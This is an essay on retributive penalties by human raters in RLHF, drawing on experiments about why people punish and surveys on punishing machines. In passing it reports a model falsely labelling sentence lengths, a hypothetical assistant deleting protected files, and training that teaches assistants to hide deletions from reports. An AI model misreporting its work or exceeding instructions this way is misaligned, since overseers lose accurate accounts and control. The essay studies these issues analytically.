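# Retributive penalties in human feedback for AI training

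## How human ratings train an AI system, and what makes a penalty retributive

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system by having people judge its outputs and then using an algorithm to adjust the system so that it produces more of what they judged favourably. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have relied on it heavily. The judges, called raters or annotators, can mark an answer down for many reasons, including that it seems to deserve a low mark, whether or not the mark improves anything. Philosophers of punishment call this kind of reason retributive. Nobody appears to have measured how often professional raters of language models act on it, so much of the relevant evidence comes from related research, such as experiments on how people punish one another.

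In a simple case, a user asks an AI assistant to tidy a project folder but leave the archive alone. The assistant deletes part of the archive, restores the files from a backup, and reports both steps. The user loses nothing. A rater reads the transcript and gives it a low score because the assistant broke an instruction.

The score may well be sensible, since an assistant that deletes things it should leave alone will eventually delete a folder that has no backup. But the rater may have chosen the score simply because she felt that a breach should be punished, without considering that risk.

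Models do make admissions of this sort. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model trained to write a separate report on its own compliance. In one example, the user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model misses the counts, labels the sentences with the required numbers anyway, and then discloses the failure in its report. OpenAI scores the report for honesty alone, and an admission there cannot lower the main answer's score. An ordinary rating does not score the admission separately, so the rater in the archive case gives one verdict on the breach, the repair and the admission.

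### From a rating to a change in behaviour

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. The policy is the AI system itself, seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. It usually starts as a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Developers have it produce outputs, and raters judge them.

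Raters can score a single answer, say from 1 to 5, but more commonly they compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In a comparison, penalizing an answer means picking the other one. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is. An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale but reduced the ratings to a binary choice before training the reward model. In such binary data, a furious rater's choice at the far end of the scale looks the same as a slight preference for the same answer.

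The reward model is a second model, trained to predict these choices. It is typically a language model with an added component that outputs one number, the score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A and B are two outputs for the same prompt. P is the probability that a rater picks A, r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for A and B, and exp is the exponential function, which here helps turn a score difference of any size into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point for A gives about 73%, a lead of two about 88%, and a deficit of one about 27%. As Lambert points out, only the difference between the scores matters. Adding ten to both leaves every prediction the same, so a score does not measure merit on an absolute scale.

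Fitting the model means adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, and training reduces the total loss. Suppose that A is the transcript with the restored archive, B is an answer that left the archive alone but tidied only half the folder, and the reward model currently scores A one point higher. The rater picks B. The model had given that choice a 27% chance, so the loss is about 1.31, against 0.31 if she had picked A. Training then lowers A's score and raises B's, in proportion to 0.73, the probability the model had given to A. The correction is therefore largest for penalties to which the model gave a low probability. Because the same parameters produce every score, the correction also changes the scores of other outputs that resemble A.

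In the last stage, an algorithm adjusts the policy so that its outputs earn high scores from the reward model on average. Developers usually add a term that keeps the policy close to where it started. The rater's judgments affect the policy at this stage only through the scores, which don't record her reasons.

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the term "reward" to the study of operant conditioning and animal behaviour, where it ranks how good an action is. They describe reward models as targets for optimisation rather than accurate pictures of human values. Reward in this sense does not require the learner to be guilty of anything.

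Human ratings are now one of several sources of feedback used in training. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes a mixture of automatic rules, human comparisons and AI graders. The human annotators compare responses on several dimensions, including instruction following, safety and factual correctness. Its successor, *GLM-5* (2026), describes combining rule-based rewards with two kinds of learned reward model and adding answers written by human experts as examples of style. Many developers also give graders written criteria. In the general form described in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the grader scores an output on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. Anthropic, which publishes a "constitution" describing the values it wants its Claude models to have, wrote in January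 2026 that Claude produces rankings of possible responses for use in training. The company also still uses human annotation as a data source, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Lambert notes that it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI. A punitive habit among raters could therefore have a large effect on some models and almost none on others.

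### Reasons for marking an answer down

Philosophers have long sorted the reasons for punishing people, and the sorting carries over to ratings with some adjustment.

Retribution is punishment imposed because the wrongdoer deserves it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), people who culpably do certain wrongs deserve to suffer in proportion to the wrong, and punishing them this way is right or good even if it brings no other benefit. The entry illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a judge must sentence a rapist who has since become too ill to commit violent crimes and has enough money that he doesn't need to commit other crimes. The judge could send him to a pleasant island and circulate staged prison footage so that the public would still be deterred. Many people feel that this would be unjust, even though punishing him would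 bring no further benefit. A rater acts on the same idea if they agree that the restored-archive transcript served the user better than the alternative and expect no improvement from a low mark, but pick the alternative anyway because they think the assistant should not get away with what it did.

Deterrence means penalising a breach so that the prospect of a penalty discourages further breaches, by the same agent or by others. Correction, which legal theorists usually discuss as reform, aims to replace bad conduct with better. *GLM-4.5* describes a purely corrective use of penalties. Some faults, such as mixing languages or repeating text, often appeared in less than 1% of outputs, so the developers collected prompts likely to trigger these faults and penalised them in the model's responses. Presumably no one thought the model deserved the penalties.

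Deterrence works between people when a would-be offender anticipates a penalty, such as a fine, and holds back. A training update does not need this anticipation, because it changes the probabilities of outputs directly. Deterrence and correction therefore use the same calculation in RLHF and differ in what would satisfy the rater. A rater who wants deterrence is satisfied once the breach scores badly, but one who wants correction also cares about what scores well in its place, and would not be satisfied with an assistant that stopped deleting files by refusing to tidy folders.

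Communication means penalising in order to tell the learner what was wrong. It can serve correction, but a rater may also want to express deserved censure whether or not the message changes anything. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) treat feedback as a way for people to convey preferences, intentions and knowledge, and they consider pairwise comparison a very limited way to do so. In the archive case, for example, a vote for B does not indicate whether the problem was the deletion, the restoration or the report.

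According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), punishment is intentionally burdensome and condemns, whereas a mere penalty, such as a parking ticket, can deter or recoup costs without condemning anyone. A low rating by itself lacks both features of punishment and is more like a parking ticket. It lowers a training signal whether or not the system feels anything. The rater's reason for giving a low rating can make it retributive.

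Whether a machine can deserve anything matters little here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desert discusses a strict view on which saying that a dog deserves a treat is false or incoherent, unless it means something else, such as that a treat will reinforce the dog's good behaviour. The entry argues that this view is too conservative, given how freely people speak of desert. Even if the strict view is right, a rater can think that an assistant deserves a low mark and act on that thought.

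### Two ways of ignoring consequences

Defining a retributive penalty as one that does not track consequences is ambiguous. "Consequences" could mean the effects of the output, which are what the answer or action brought about in the world, or the effects of the penalty itself, mainly the change in how the system behaves later.

Suppose a rater bases her marks on the damage, taking off one point when the assistant permanently deletes one file and four points when it deletes a thousand. The developer then tells her that low marks for reported deletions have been teaching the assistant to leave deletions out of its reports. She still takes off the same points because the damage is the same. She sets the penalty according to the effects of the output, without considering the effects of the penalty itself.

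Suppose a medical assistant guesses a drug dose without looking it up, the guess is right, and the patient is fine. A second rater marks the answer down because she wants fewer guesses, and she would have marked it down by the same amount if the patient had fallen ill. If the developer told her that the assistant must now look up every dose, so her mark could no longer change anything, she would see no point in giving it. She bases the penalty on the effect she expects it to have, not on what this particular answer caused. The general danger of guessing matters to her as a reason to discourage future guesses.

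Only the first rater might be retributive, even though she is the one who pays attention to harm. Retributive theory holds that a penalty should be proportionate to the wrong, so a rater who wants wrongs repaid will often penalise more where the damage is greater. We would therefore learn little about whether raters are retributive from finding that they mark harmful answers down more heavily. A more informative test is whether the penalty stays the same when the penalty's expected effects change. In the archive case, the absence of lasting damage shows only that the rater ignored the outcome of that episode. Like the rater of the lucky guess, she might still have been concerned with the outcome of the next one.

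Raters' motives will often be mixed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on retributive justice, the legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that desert is sufficient reason to punish, but accepts that other goods can outweigh the good of punishing minor wrongs. A rater who agrees with Moore might drop a penalty on learning that it would do serious damage. So a penalty can be partly retributive even if the rater reduces it somewhat when its effects look bad. The retributive part is whatever remains when the rater expects no good from the penalty.

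### Anger, mistakes and rules

A retributive motive does not make a penalty harmful. If one rater marks down the archive transcript in a temper and another does so after calmly weighing the risk of future deletions, the reward model receives the same label, and the assistant may become more careful with archives in both cases. Well-meant ratings can also train the wrong behavior. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of it. The hand learned to move into the judges' line of sight instead of toward the object, because they could not tell the difference on the screen.

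Whether a penalty is retributive doesn't depend on whether the rater is angry. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished retribution from revenge partly because revenge involves pleasure in another's suffering, while retribution may involve no particular emotion. A rater can calmly penalise an assistant solely because they think it deserves it, or penalise it in irritation while trying to correct its behaviour.

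Retribution also differs from plain error, which raters make when they are tired or when pay per example encourages them to rush. Suppose that each rater hits the wrong button one time in ten. A pair that would have split 73 to 27 then splits about 68 to 32, and an evenly matched pair stays at 50 to 50, so the errors shrink the differences between scores without reversing their order. Suppose instead that one rater in ten always votes against the transcript with the admitted breach, and the others vote as before. The evenly matched pair now splits 45 to 55. More ratings will not remove this bias, and the reward model will learn it more reliably. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias", but a punitive habit that many raters shared would be an exception to the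 "low-bias" part.

A consistent bias in ratings doesn't prove retribution, because mistakes can also lean in one direction. Casper and colleagues mention that asking annotators to pick text that satisfies certain constraints can lead them to prefer evasive answers. Given more time and the missing facts, a rater will withdraw a mistaken penalty but stand by one she thinks the output deserves.

Rule-following is harder to separate from retribution. Buyers of rating data agree detailed instructions with their suppliers. Suppose one such guide tells raters to deduct two points for any broken instruction. A rater who follows it will penalise the archive transcript regardless of the consequences of the breach or the penalty. Her scores will look like those of a retributive colleague, though she may never have considered what the system deserved. The same is true of a rater who sees her task as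 reporting how good an answer is, and does so accurately even when she knows that nobody will train on the result.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the reason for having a system of punishment from the principles that decide who is punished and how much. A labelling guide can have the same two layers. Its author may want assistants that reliably follow instructions and may choose a flat deduction as the simplest means. Raters can then apply the deduction without thinking about its effects, which the author already considered when writing the rule. A rater's own motive shows when she departs from the guide or has to fill a gap in it, for example by deducting three points instead of the specified two, or by deciding how much a repair should count when the guide doesn't mention repaired damage.

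## What experiments show about why people punish one another

A low score looks the same whether the rater wants retribution for a breach or wants to prevent the next one. Psychologists and economists face the same problem when they study why people impose prison sentences and fines. They usually keep the wrongdoing the same, vary what the punishment could achieve, and see whether people change the punishment. The participants in the experiments below were mostly students and potential jurors, and they punished people or companies rather than rating a language model.

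### Sentences and the chance of getting caught

If the police catch one offender in ten, a fine of $1,000 costs offenders $100 per offence on average. Someone who wants to discourage a crime that usually goes undetected should therefore impose heavier penalties on the few offenders who are caught. Someone who only wants offenders to get what they deserve has no reason to do this, since the crime is just as wrong however good the police are.

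Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, built their experiments on this difference. They gave 336 Princeton students a short description of a crime and asked how severely to punish it, from 1 to 7. To vary what the offender deserved, they described either embezzlement or the dumping of toxic waste for profit, or else changed the embezzler's motive: he passed the money to underpaid workers overseas, or he spent it on gambling debts and a lavish life. To vary the need for deterrence, they changed how hard the crime was to detect, or how much publicity the sentence would get. (A sentence that nobody hears about cannot discourage anyone else.)

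The more blameworthy crimes received an average of 5.4 and the less blameworthy ones 4.1. The need for deterrence made almost no difference. When it went from low to high, the average went from 4.09 to 4.17 for the less blameworthy crimes and from 5.34 to 5.46 for the more blameworthy ones.

In a second study, with 329 students, the researchers checked whether students had overlooked the details about detection. Those who read about a crime that was hard to detect rated the difficulty of detection at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 2.8 for the easy version. They had noticed the difference, but their sentences still depended only on blameworthiness, at three to four weeks in jail for the milder crime and a year for the worse one. The researchers then explained both theories to 96 of the students and asked them to sentence the offender again under each. The "deserved" sentence averaged 3.7, almost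 the same as the 3.8 they had given unprompted. The "deterrent" sentence averaged 4.8, but the students raised it whether or not the crime was hard to detect.

The heavier sentences for toxic dumping are weak evidence of retribution, because someone who cares only about prevention also has more reason to prevent poisoning than embezzlement. Carlsmith and colleagues reply that the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham's theory of deterrence leaves out the seriousness of the offence, and that the embezzler's motive changed the sentence even when the offence was the same. Their first point seems too strict, since many versions of deterrence theory do count the size of the harm. Better evidence of retribution is that detection and publicity did not change the sentences.

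An earlier study by the same three researchers, *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), varied how likely the offender was to commit similar crimes again. Sentences rose with the seriousness of the offence but did not change with the risk of another one. This result counts against another forward-looking motive, the wish to lock dangerous people up to prevent further harm.

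Students might sentence differently from jurors. In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999) gave each of 699 jury-eligible citizens in Phoenix, Arizona, three cases in which a company's recklessness had injured someone. In one, a child swallowed allergy pills from a bottle falsely labelled childproof. A jury had already awarded the victim $200,000 in compensation, and the participants had to choose punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish and deter. The researchers told them that companies pay compensation in only 1 in 100, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 such situations.

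Under the standard economic theory, a company that pays for only one in five of the harms it causes should pay five times the harm, which here means $800,000 on top of the compensation. A company that pays for only one in a hundred should pay a hundred times the harm, or an extra $19.8 million. Participants awarded about $1.01 million on average in the first case and $894,000 in the second. The second average was lower, although deterrence would require it to be higher, and the difference was not statistically significant.

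Schkade and colleagues point out that the jurors may have cared about deterrence without seeing how the chance of detection bears on it. The researchers therefore put the question directly to 84 law students at the University of Chicago, where first-year courses teach the theory of deterrence. In one problem, a judge cancelled punitive damages because victims of this kind were certain to claim compensation anyway, and 84% of the students disagreed with him. In the other, the tax authority proposed higher penalties in Utah because it had too few agents there, and 75% disagreed. Ignorance of the theory can hardly explain these answers. However, students may have opposed the Utah proposal simply because it treated the citizens of two states differently.

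### Penalties that change nothing, or make things worse

Changing the chance of detection is an indirect way to vary what a punishment achieves. In *Intuitions about penalties and compensation in the context of tort law* (1993), Baron and Ritov told participants directly what a penalty would achieve. The participants included students, economists and retired judges, and the cases concerned injuries from vaccines and birth control pills. As Schkade and colleagues describe the design, a higher penalty in one case would make the company try harder to produce a safer product. In the other, it would probably make the company abandon the product and leave the public with less safe alternatives. Most participants, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both cases.

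In a related case, the penalty could not affect anyone's future behaviour, because it was secret and the company was insured and about to go out of business. The secrecy meant that the penalty could not warn other companies, and the closure meant that this one could not learn from it. People did not reduce the penalty. But the insurance also meant that the penalty would hardly hurt the company, so some participants may not have wanted to make it suffer at all. They may have been applying a rule about how much a company should pay for such an injury, much as a rater can apply a flat deduction from a labelling guide.

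Schkade and colleagues also summarise an experiment about hazardous waste. People preferred making a company clean up its own waste, even if that waste threatened nobody, to spending the same money on far more dangerous waste left by a company that no longer existed. Their preference for making the responsible party pay would have left the public less safe.

### Punishment the offender never learns of

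Handing out an imaginary sentence costs nothing, but in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014), people could spend real money on punishment. In the game, a punisher and a bystander could each entrust five Swiss francs to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee returned nothing, a quarter or half of it. In some rounds the trustee decided how much the punisher got back and a computer decided for the bystander, while in others the trustee decided for the bystander and the computer for the punisher. The punisher then received another five francs and could spend any part of it to reduce the trustee's earnings by two francs for every franc spent.

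In the open rounds, the trustee received a letter reporting any punishment. In the hidden rounds he was never told, and he could not work it out from his earnings because he did not know how much he had originally received. The 111 punishers, all men and on average 23 years old, had to pass a quiz on this difference before they started. Each played 54 rounds with different people, and one randomly drawn round counted for payment.

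A trustee who doesn't know he was punished can't be discouraged from cheating again or learn from the punishment that he did wrong. Punishers still paid for hidden punishment, and they spent more when the trustee had been unfair. The trustee's conduct had an effect on spending of 0.74 when punishment was hidden and 0.99 when it was open, as measured by Cohen's d, where 0.5 is usually considered a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

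Envy could produce the same pattern, since a trustee who returns nothing ends up richer than one who returns half. Spite, the wish to see another person's preferences frustrated for its own sake, could also produce it. Crockett and colleagues therefore included rounds in which the computer made all the trustee's decisions. Punishers spent more on hidden punishment when the trustee had chosen the return than when the computer had chosen the same amount, especially when the return was zero. Neither envy nor indiscriminate spite can explain the difference, because the payoffs were identical. A few punishers paid to punish trustees who had returned half, and they spent as much in hidden rounds as in open ones. Crockett and colleagues suspect that these punishers just wanted to do damage.

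Retribution was weaker when the trustee had cheated the bystander instead of the punisher. People were still more likely to secretly punish an unfair trustee than a fair one, but the difference in how much they spent on punishment narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). Raters usually read answers written for somebody else, so this weaker result is the closer comparison to their situation.

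### Anger and rejected offers

The punishers in Zurich may have suspected that the researchers would see their choices, since their pay depended on them. Some might have punished to look like people who stand up to cheats. Experiments with the ultimatum game, which researchers have also used to train AI systems, address this possibility.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing. Responders often reject low offers, but their reasons are hard to identify because a rejection both hurts the proposer and sends him a message. In 2009, Yamagishi and his colleagues changed the rules so that the proposer kept his share whatever the responder did, and in one version never learned the responder's choice. Many responders still gave up their own share. In *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven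 by Negative Emotions* (2012), Ma, Li and colleagues objected that these responders may have felt that the experimenters knew their choices, and reran the games with stricter privacy.

In one experiment, 427 students at a Chinese university each took an envelope of money into a cubicle, where they either kept the money or rejected it by leaving it in the envelope. They then dropped the sealed envelope into a ballot box. Some students were alone in the cubicle, while others had an experimenter watching them. When the offer was two yuan out of ten, about 59% of the observed students rejected it, whether or not the proposer would find out. With nobody watching, 52.6% rejected it if the proposer would find out and 31.3% if he would not. Many of the rejections therefore depended on an audience, but almost a third of students gave up the money even when nobody was watching and the proposer would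 neither lose anything nor find out.

Ma and colleagues attribute the private rejections to negative emotions such as anger, but they inferred this by ruling out other motives and did not measure anger. In their questionnaire, 35.9% of the students said they would reject two yuan out of ten in full privacy and 7.6% said they would reject an equal split, which is consistent with anger at unfairness. But 26.1% also said they would reject nine yuan out of ten, which anger at a stingy proposer cannot explain. Some of the other rejections may therefore come from a dislike of unequal shares in general or from careless answers. A rejection that takes nothing from the proposer is also not much of a punishment and looks more like a refusal to go along with an insult.

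Studies of sentencing measured anger more directly. In the first study by Carlsmith and colleagues, the students' moral outrage and their sense of the crime's seriousness together accounted for the whole effect of blameworthiness on the sentence, and in the second they accounted for part of it. In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein (2024) reviews a decade of research with Kahneman and others and reports that people's outrage at a company's conduct closely predicted how severely they wanted to punish it. Discussion made strong reactions stronger. In an experiment with about 3,000 people in juries of six, the median juror privately awarded $450,000 in a case about a defective yacht, while the median jury awarded $1 million.

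However, these are mostly correlations. A person who considers a crime serious will probably both report outrage and recommend a heavy sentence, even if the outrage did not cause the recommendation.

### The reasons people give

People tend to endorse deterrence when asked about punishment in general terms. In a third study by Carlsmith and colleagues, 351 students read about an embezzlement and rated their support for each theory of punishment from 1 to 7. Support averaged 5.4 for desert and 4.7 for deterrence, both above the midpoint. When the students divided a company's efforts between catching this embezzler and preventing future crimes, they gave more to prevention (5.5 versus 4.2). But when they sentenced the embezzler, the chance of detection again made no difference, while the average sentence varied with his motive, from 5.3 to 6.7.

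In the first study, students who said they favoured deterrence and rejected desert responded slightly more to the deterrence details than other students did, but this effect was tiny compared with that of blameworthiness.

*On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) found the same gap outside Princeton, in two nationally representative samples. In the abstract, people supported laws designed to deter, but they rejected the consequences of those laws. Carlsmith's earlier set of three studies, *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment* (2006), examined which information people consider when they decide on a punishment. "People don't seem to know why they punish," he told Science News.

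Crockett and colleagues compared the punishers' stated motives with their spending. On a five-point scale, the punishers rated deterrence as a motive at 3.06 and retribution at 1.75. The deterrence ratings correlated with the extra money a punisher spent when the trustee would find out (r = 0.42), but the retribution ratings were practically uncorrelated with punishment hidden from the trustee (r = 0.02). The punishers may not have recognised their retributive motive, or they may have preferred not to admit it.

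*What Motivates Direct and Indirect Punishment?* found a similar mismatch among 308 people who read descriptions of offences. Those who said they cared about deterrence also said they were more inclined to punish. But when the researchers varied whether others would see the punishment, which matters a great deal for deterring them, the inclination did not change. It rose only with the severity of the offence. We would therefore learn little about whether raters are retributive by asking them.

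### Punishing bad luck

Suppose two drivers look at their phones for the same few seconds on equally busy streets. One hits a cyclist and the other gets home safely. Both took the same risk, but many people would punish the first driver more. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

In *Shared outrage and erratic awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), jury-eligible people set punitive damages in personal injury cases, and their awards depended strongly on how badly the victim had been harmed. Schkade and colleagues add that, in this line of research, greater harm increased people's wish to punish but not their outrage at the conduct. Two companies could therefore seem equally reckless, but the one whose victim was hurt more badly would pay more.

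Outcome bias is a different failure from ignoring consequences. A person who shows it pays close attention to what the act caused but overlooks that luck decided the result. In the archive case, it would make a rater lenient, because the backup happened to prevent any loss to the user.

It is reasonable to consider an act's result when nobody knew how risky the act was, because a bad result is some evidence that it was riskier than it seemed. Doing so becomes a bias when the risk is already known, since the result then adds no information about it.

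### When people do punish to prevent harm

The same experiments also provide evidence that punishers care about consequences. Crockett's punishers paid more when an unfair trustee would learn of the punishment, and in Ma's fully anonymous games the rejection rate rose by about 21 percentage points when the proposer would hear of the rejection. Both results suggest that people want to send the offender a message, perhaps to improve his behaviour. Crockett and colleagues acknowledge the less generous possibility that the punisher wants the trustee to feel bad as well as lose money.

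*Third-Party Punishment* (2014) found that groups, unlike individuals, punished more when the penalty could deter than when it could only be retributive. Darley et al.'s study of repeat offending included a case in which a brain tumour had caused the offender's violence. In that case, people did want to confine him to prevent further harm. People seem able to set aside what the offender deserves when a case does not look like a deliberate wrong.

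When participants in sentencing experiments give the same sentence whatever the chance of detection, this may reflect a lack of thought as much as a belief in desert. Baron and Ritov (2009), in *The Role of Probability of Detection in Judgments of Punishment*, ran nine experiments, one of them with Israeli judges. Almost no participants took the chance of detection into account when they saw cases separately, but a substantial minority did when they saw cases with different chances side by side. In one study, prompting people to think about deterrent effects also made them pay more attention to the chance of detection. More participants considered it relevant than considered it unfair to use. Baron and Ritov suggest that people who look at a single case often fail to think about secondary effects, such as a sentence's effect on future crime.

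This explanation fits the Princeton students and the Phoenix jurors well. It fits less well where the researchers spelled out the penalty's effects, as they did for the secret and insured one, and it hardly fits the hidden punishers, who had just passed a quiz on the point. People therefore still punish partly for retribution after thinking about consequences, though probably less than the sentencing studies alone suggest.

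The type of harm may matter too. *When does the chance of getting caught matter?*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports five experiments in which people recommended harsher punishments for property crimes when the offender was less likely to be caught, though the increase was smaller than economic models would prescribe. For crimes that caused bodily injury, the chance of capture made no difference. This fits the Phoenix study, where every victim had suffered a bodily injury. It conflicts with the Princeton results, because embezzlement is a property crime and the students ignored the chance of detection there as well. That conflict is unresolved, so it is too strong to say without qualification that people ignore deterrence.

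### Why retribution might have evolved

Punishing someone takes effort and invites retaliation, and it does not undo the harm. A person who weighed this each time would let many offences pass, and others could take advantage of that. Someone who predictably gets angry and strikes back, even when it leaves them worse off, is a worse target. Natural selection could therefore have favoured retributive anger because it deterred people, even though the angry person thinks only about what the offender deserves. Yamagishi and his colleagues gave a similar explanation of why people in their experiments rejected offers, arguing that emotion commits people to a response whatever its consequences.

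Some experimental evidence supports the idea that punishment protects the punisher. Krasnow et al. (2016) studied people who could punish someone for mistreating a third person. When participants had no information about how the offender would treat them, they inferred it from how he had treated the third person, and this inference predicted whether they punished him. When they did have that information, it drove their punishment. Krasnow et al. conclude that the psychology of punishment evolved to defend personal interests. If so, people who retaliate on behalf of strangers are partly responding to a threat to themselves.

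Crockett and colleagues note that in most models of how punishment evolved, it works by leaving cheats worse off, so that they have fewer descendants. This doesn't require deterrence, because the cheats don't have to learn anything or even know that anyone punished them. Hidden punishment fits these models better than it fits a theory in which punishment evolved to change the offender's behaviour.

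If retribution evolved because it deterred, that would explain why people have the motive, but the motive itself would still not be a concern for consequences. Hunger evolved because eating kept our ancestors alive, but people eat because they are hungry, and they can keep eating when it does them no good. Similarly, a retributive feeling can persist where punishment no longer deters anyone, as it did in the hidden rounds in Zurich.

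## Whether people penalise AI systems without regard to consequences

Surveys and experiments suggest that many people keep some retributive motives when they judge software, even though these motives presumably evolved for dealing with other people and a low score does not necessarily harm a language model. However, in the studies closest to AI training, people also chose penalties because of what the AI would learn from them.

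### Wanting to punish a machine

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) asked 3,315 US residents to judge a harmful act in medicine or war. Each respondent read about one offender, either an AI program, a robot or a human, and rated how much to punish it on a four-point scale from 0 to 3. The average rating was 1.42 for machines and 2.41 for humans.

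Respondents were deeply divided over how much to punish machines. Their answers averaged 1.42 on a four-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.28. That combination is possible only if about 70% of respondents chose one end of the scale or the other, with roughly a third wanting no punishment and roughly a third wanting the maximum. If raters are divided in the same way, a minority of them could be giving most of the retributive penalties.

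Before reading the case, respondents whose case involved a machine offender rated what punishing it could achieve, on a five-point scale centred on zero. They doubted that punishment would work as retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from further offences (−0.75), but they thought the machine could learn from its wrongful actions (0.55). A second study, with a demographically representative sample of 244 people, gave similar results.

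Respondents' doubts about retribution don't rule out a retributive motive, because they were judging whether punishment would succeed as retribution, and people can want something they don't expect to get. The philosopher John Danaher has described a "retribution gap", in which people look for a culpable wrongdoer after a harm and find only a machine, which is not a suitable culprit. Lima's respondents rated the machines' awareness of their own actions at only 0.54 out of 3, yet most still wanted some punishment.

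Respondents' belief that machines can learn had practically no correlation with how much they punished them (r = −0.02). If people punished machines in order to correct them, those who held this belief should have punished more. Respondents who expected punishment to deter the machine did punish more (r = 0.34), as did those who expected it to work as retribution (r = 0.28). So beliefs about consequences were related to how much people punished, although some respondents may simply have wanted their later answers to agree with their earlier ones.

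The missing link with learning also does not show that respondents ignored consequences. Lima and colleagues point out that legal punishment does not reprogram a machine, so a respondent could believe that a machine can learn and still think that a court is the wrong place to teach it. A low rating used in training does change the machine, and the survey does not show whether the same people would ignore that effect.

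It is also unclear what respondents imagined when they thought of punishing a machine. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025), a review of research on the wish to punish AI, mentions a study of driverless cars that treated destroying the car as equivalent to punishing a person. Someone who wants a faulty program destroyed may want retribution, but someone who imagines retraining it wants correction, though they call it punishment.

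Lima's respondents also wanted to punish the people and companies behind the machine. Survey respondents can answer a separate question about the manufacturer, but a rater who is annoyed with the developer can only mark down the output.

### A robot that admits a fault

The assistant in the archive case reported its own mistake. *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) studied how people treat a robot that similarly reports its own failure. A small humanoid robot told participants about a runaway train with four miners on board. The robot could have flipped a switch to divert the train, which would have killed one other miner, but it did nothing and the four died. The robot reported this flatly to some participants, while with the others it said that it felt guilty and ashamed, looked down, and lit its eyes blue to express sadness.

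The researchers showed videos of the robot to 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people online, and 106 people met the robot in a Dutch laboratory. On a scale from 1 (no punishment) to 7 (maximal punishment), the online participants wanted little punishment for the deaths, averaging 2.64 in the American study and 2.18 in the Dutch one. Despite the paper's title, they blamed the robot slightly more than they wanted to punish it (averages of 3.13 and 2.59). The title is based on the main analyses, in which the mental capacities that people saw in the robot helped predict how much they wanted to punish it, but not how much they blamed it.

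In the laboratory, the capacities people perceived in the robot predicted neither blame nor punishment. Lee and colleagues conclude that people who met the robot were unwilling to blame or punish it, but a failure to predict who will punish does not show that nobody wants to. They suggest that laboratory participants may have held back because they had met the experimenters, whereas online participants were anonymous. Like the online participants, raters mostly work at a screen and never meet the developers, so the online studies are the better comparison.

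Lee and colleagues suggest that a contrite tone could soften a rater's penalty, but their data are hard to interpret. In one analysis of the American study, people who saw more capacity for feeling in the robot wanted to punish it more. In the Dutch online study, the effect of perceived feeling depended on how capable of thought and planning the robot seemed. These results give no firm reason to expect an assistant that apologises for deleting files to score better or worse than one that reports the deletion plainly.

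In the laboratory, people whose anger rose during the session tended to want more punishment (r = 0.35), as did those whose disgust rose (r = 0.40). As in the sentencing studies, these correlations do not show that the emotion caused the wish to punish. In the American study, people who would have flipped the switch themselves blamed the robot more than people who would have left it alone (3.01 against 2.18). Some of the blame therefore reflected disagreement about the right choice, and a low rating can reflect that too.

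### Little satisfaction, but some willingness to pay

Punishing a machine seems less satisfying than punishing a person. Eng and Yam report a series of experiments in *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* in which people saw machines as capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it, but felt less strongly afterwards that justice had been done. Only some of these findings held up in follow-up experiments. Eng and Yam tested two possible reasons for the difference, one based on punishment as communication and the other on punishment as retribution.

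People may keep punishing even if it brings them little satisfaction, because the satisfaction comes after the penalty and they may not foresee that it will be disappointing. Over hundreds of ratings, a retributive rater might lose interest in penalising a machine or keep penalising it because no single low score feels like enough.

Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of a common fund. Participants gave up some of their own reward to reduce the computer's, and later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. This looks like retribution, since taking money from a program does not make it worse off. But the participants' later comments suggest that they did not fully endorse the impulse. A rater with the same impulse might withdraw the penalty after a moment's thought, in which case the penalty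 would be closer to a mistake than to a settled judgment about desert.

### Whether people are harsher on an AI than on a person

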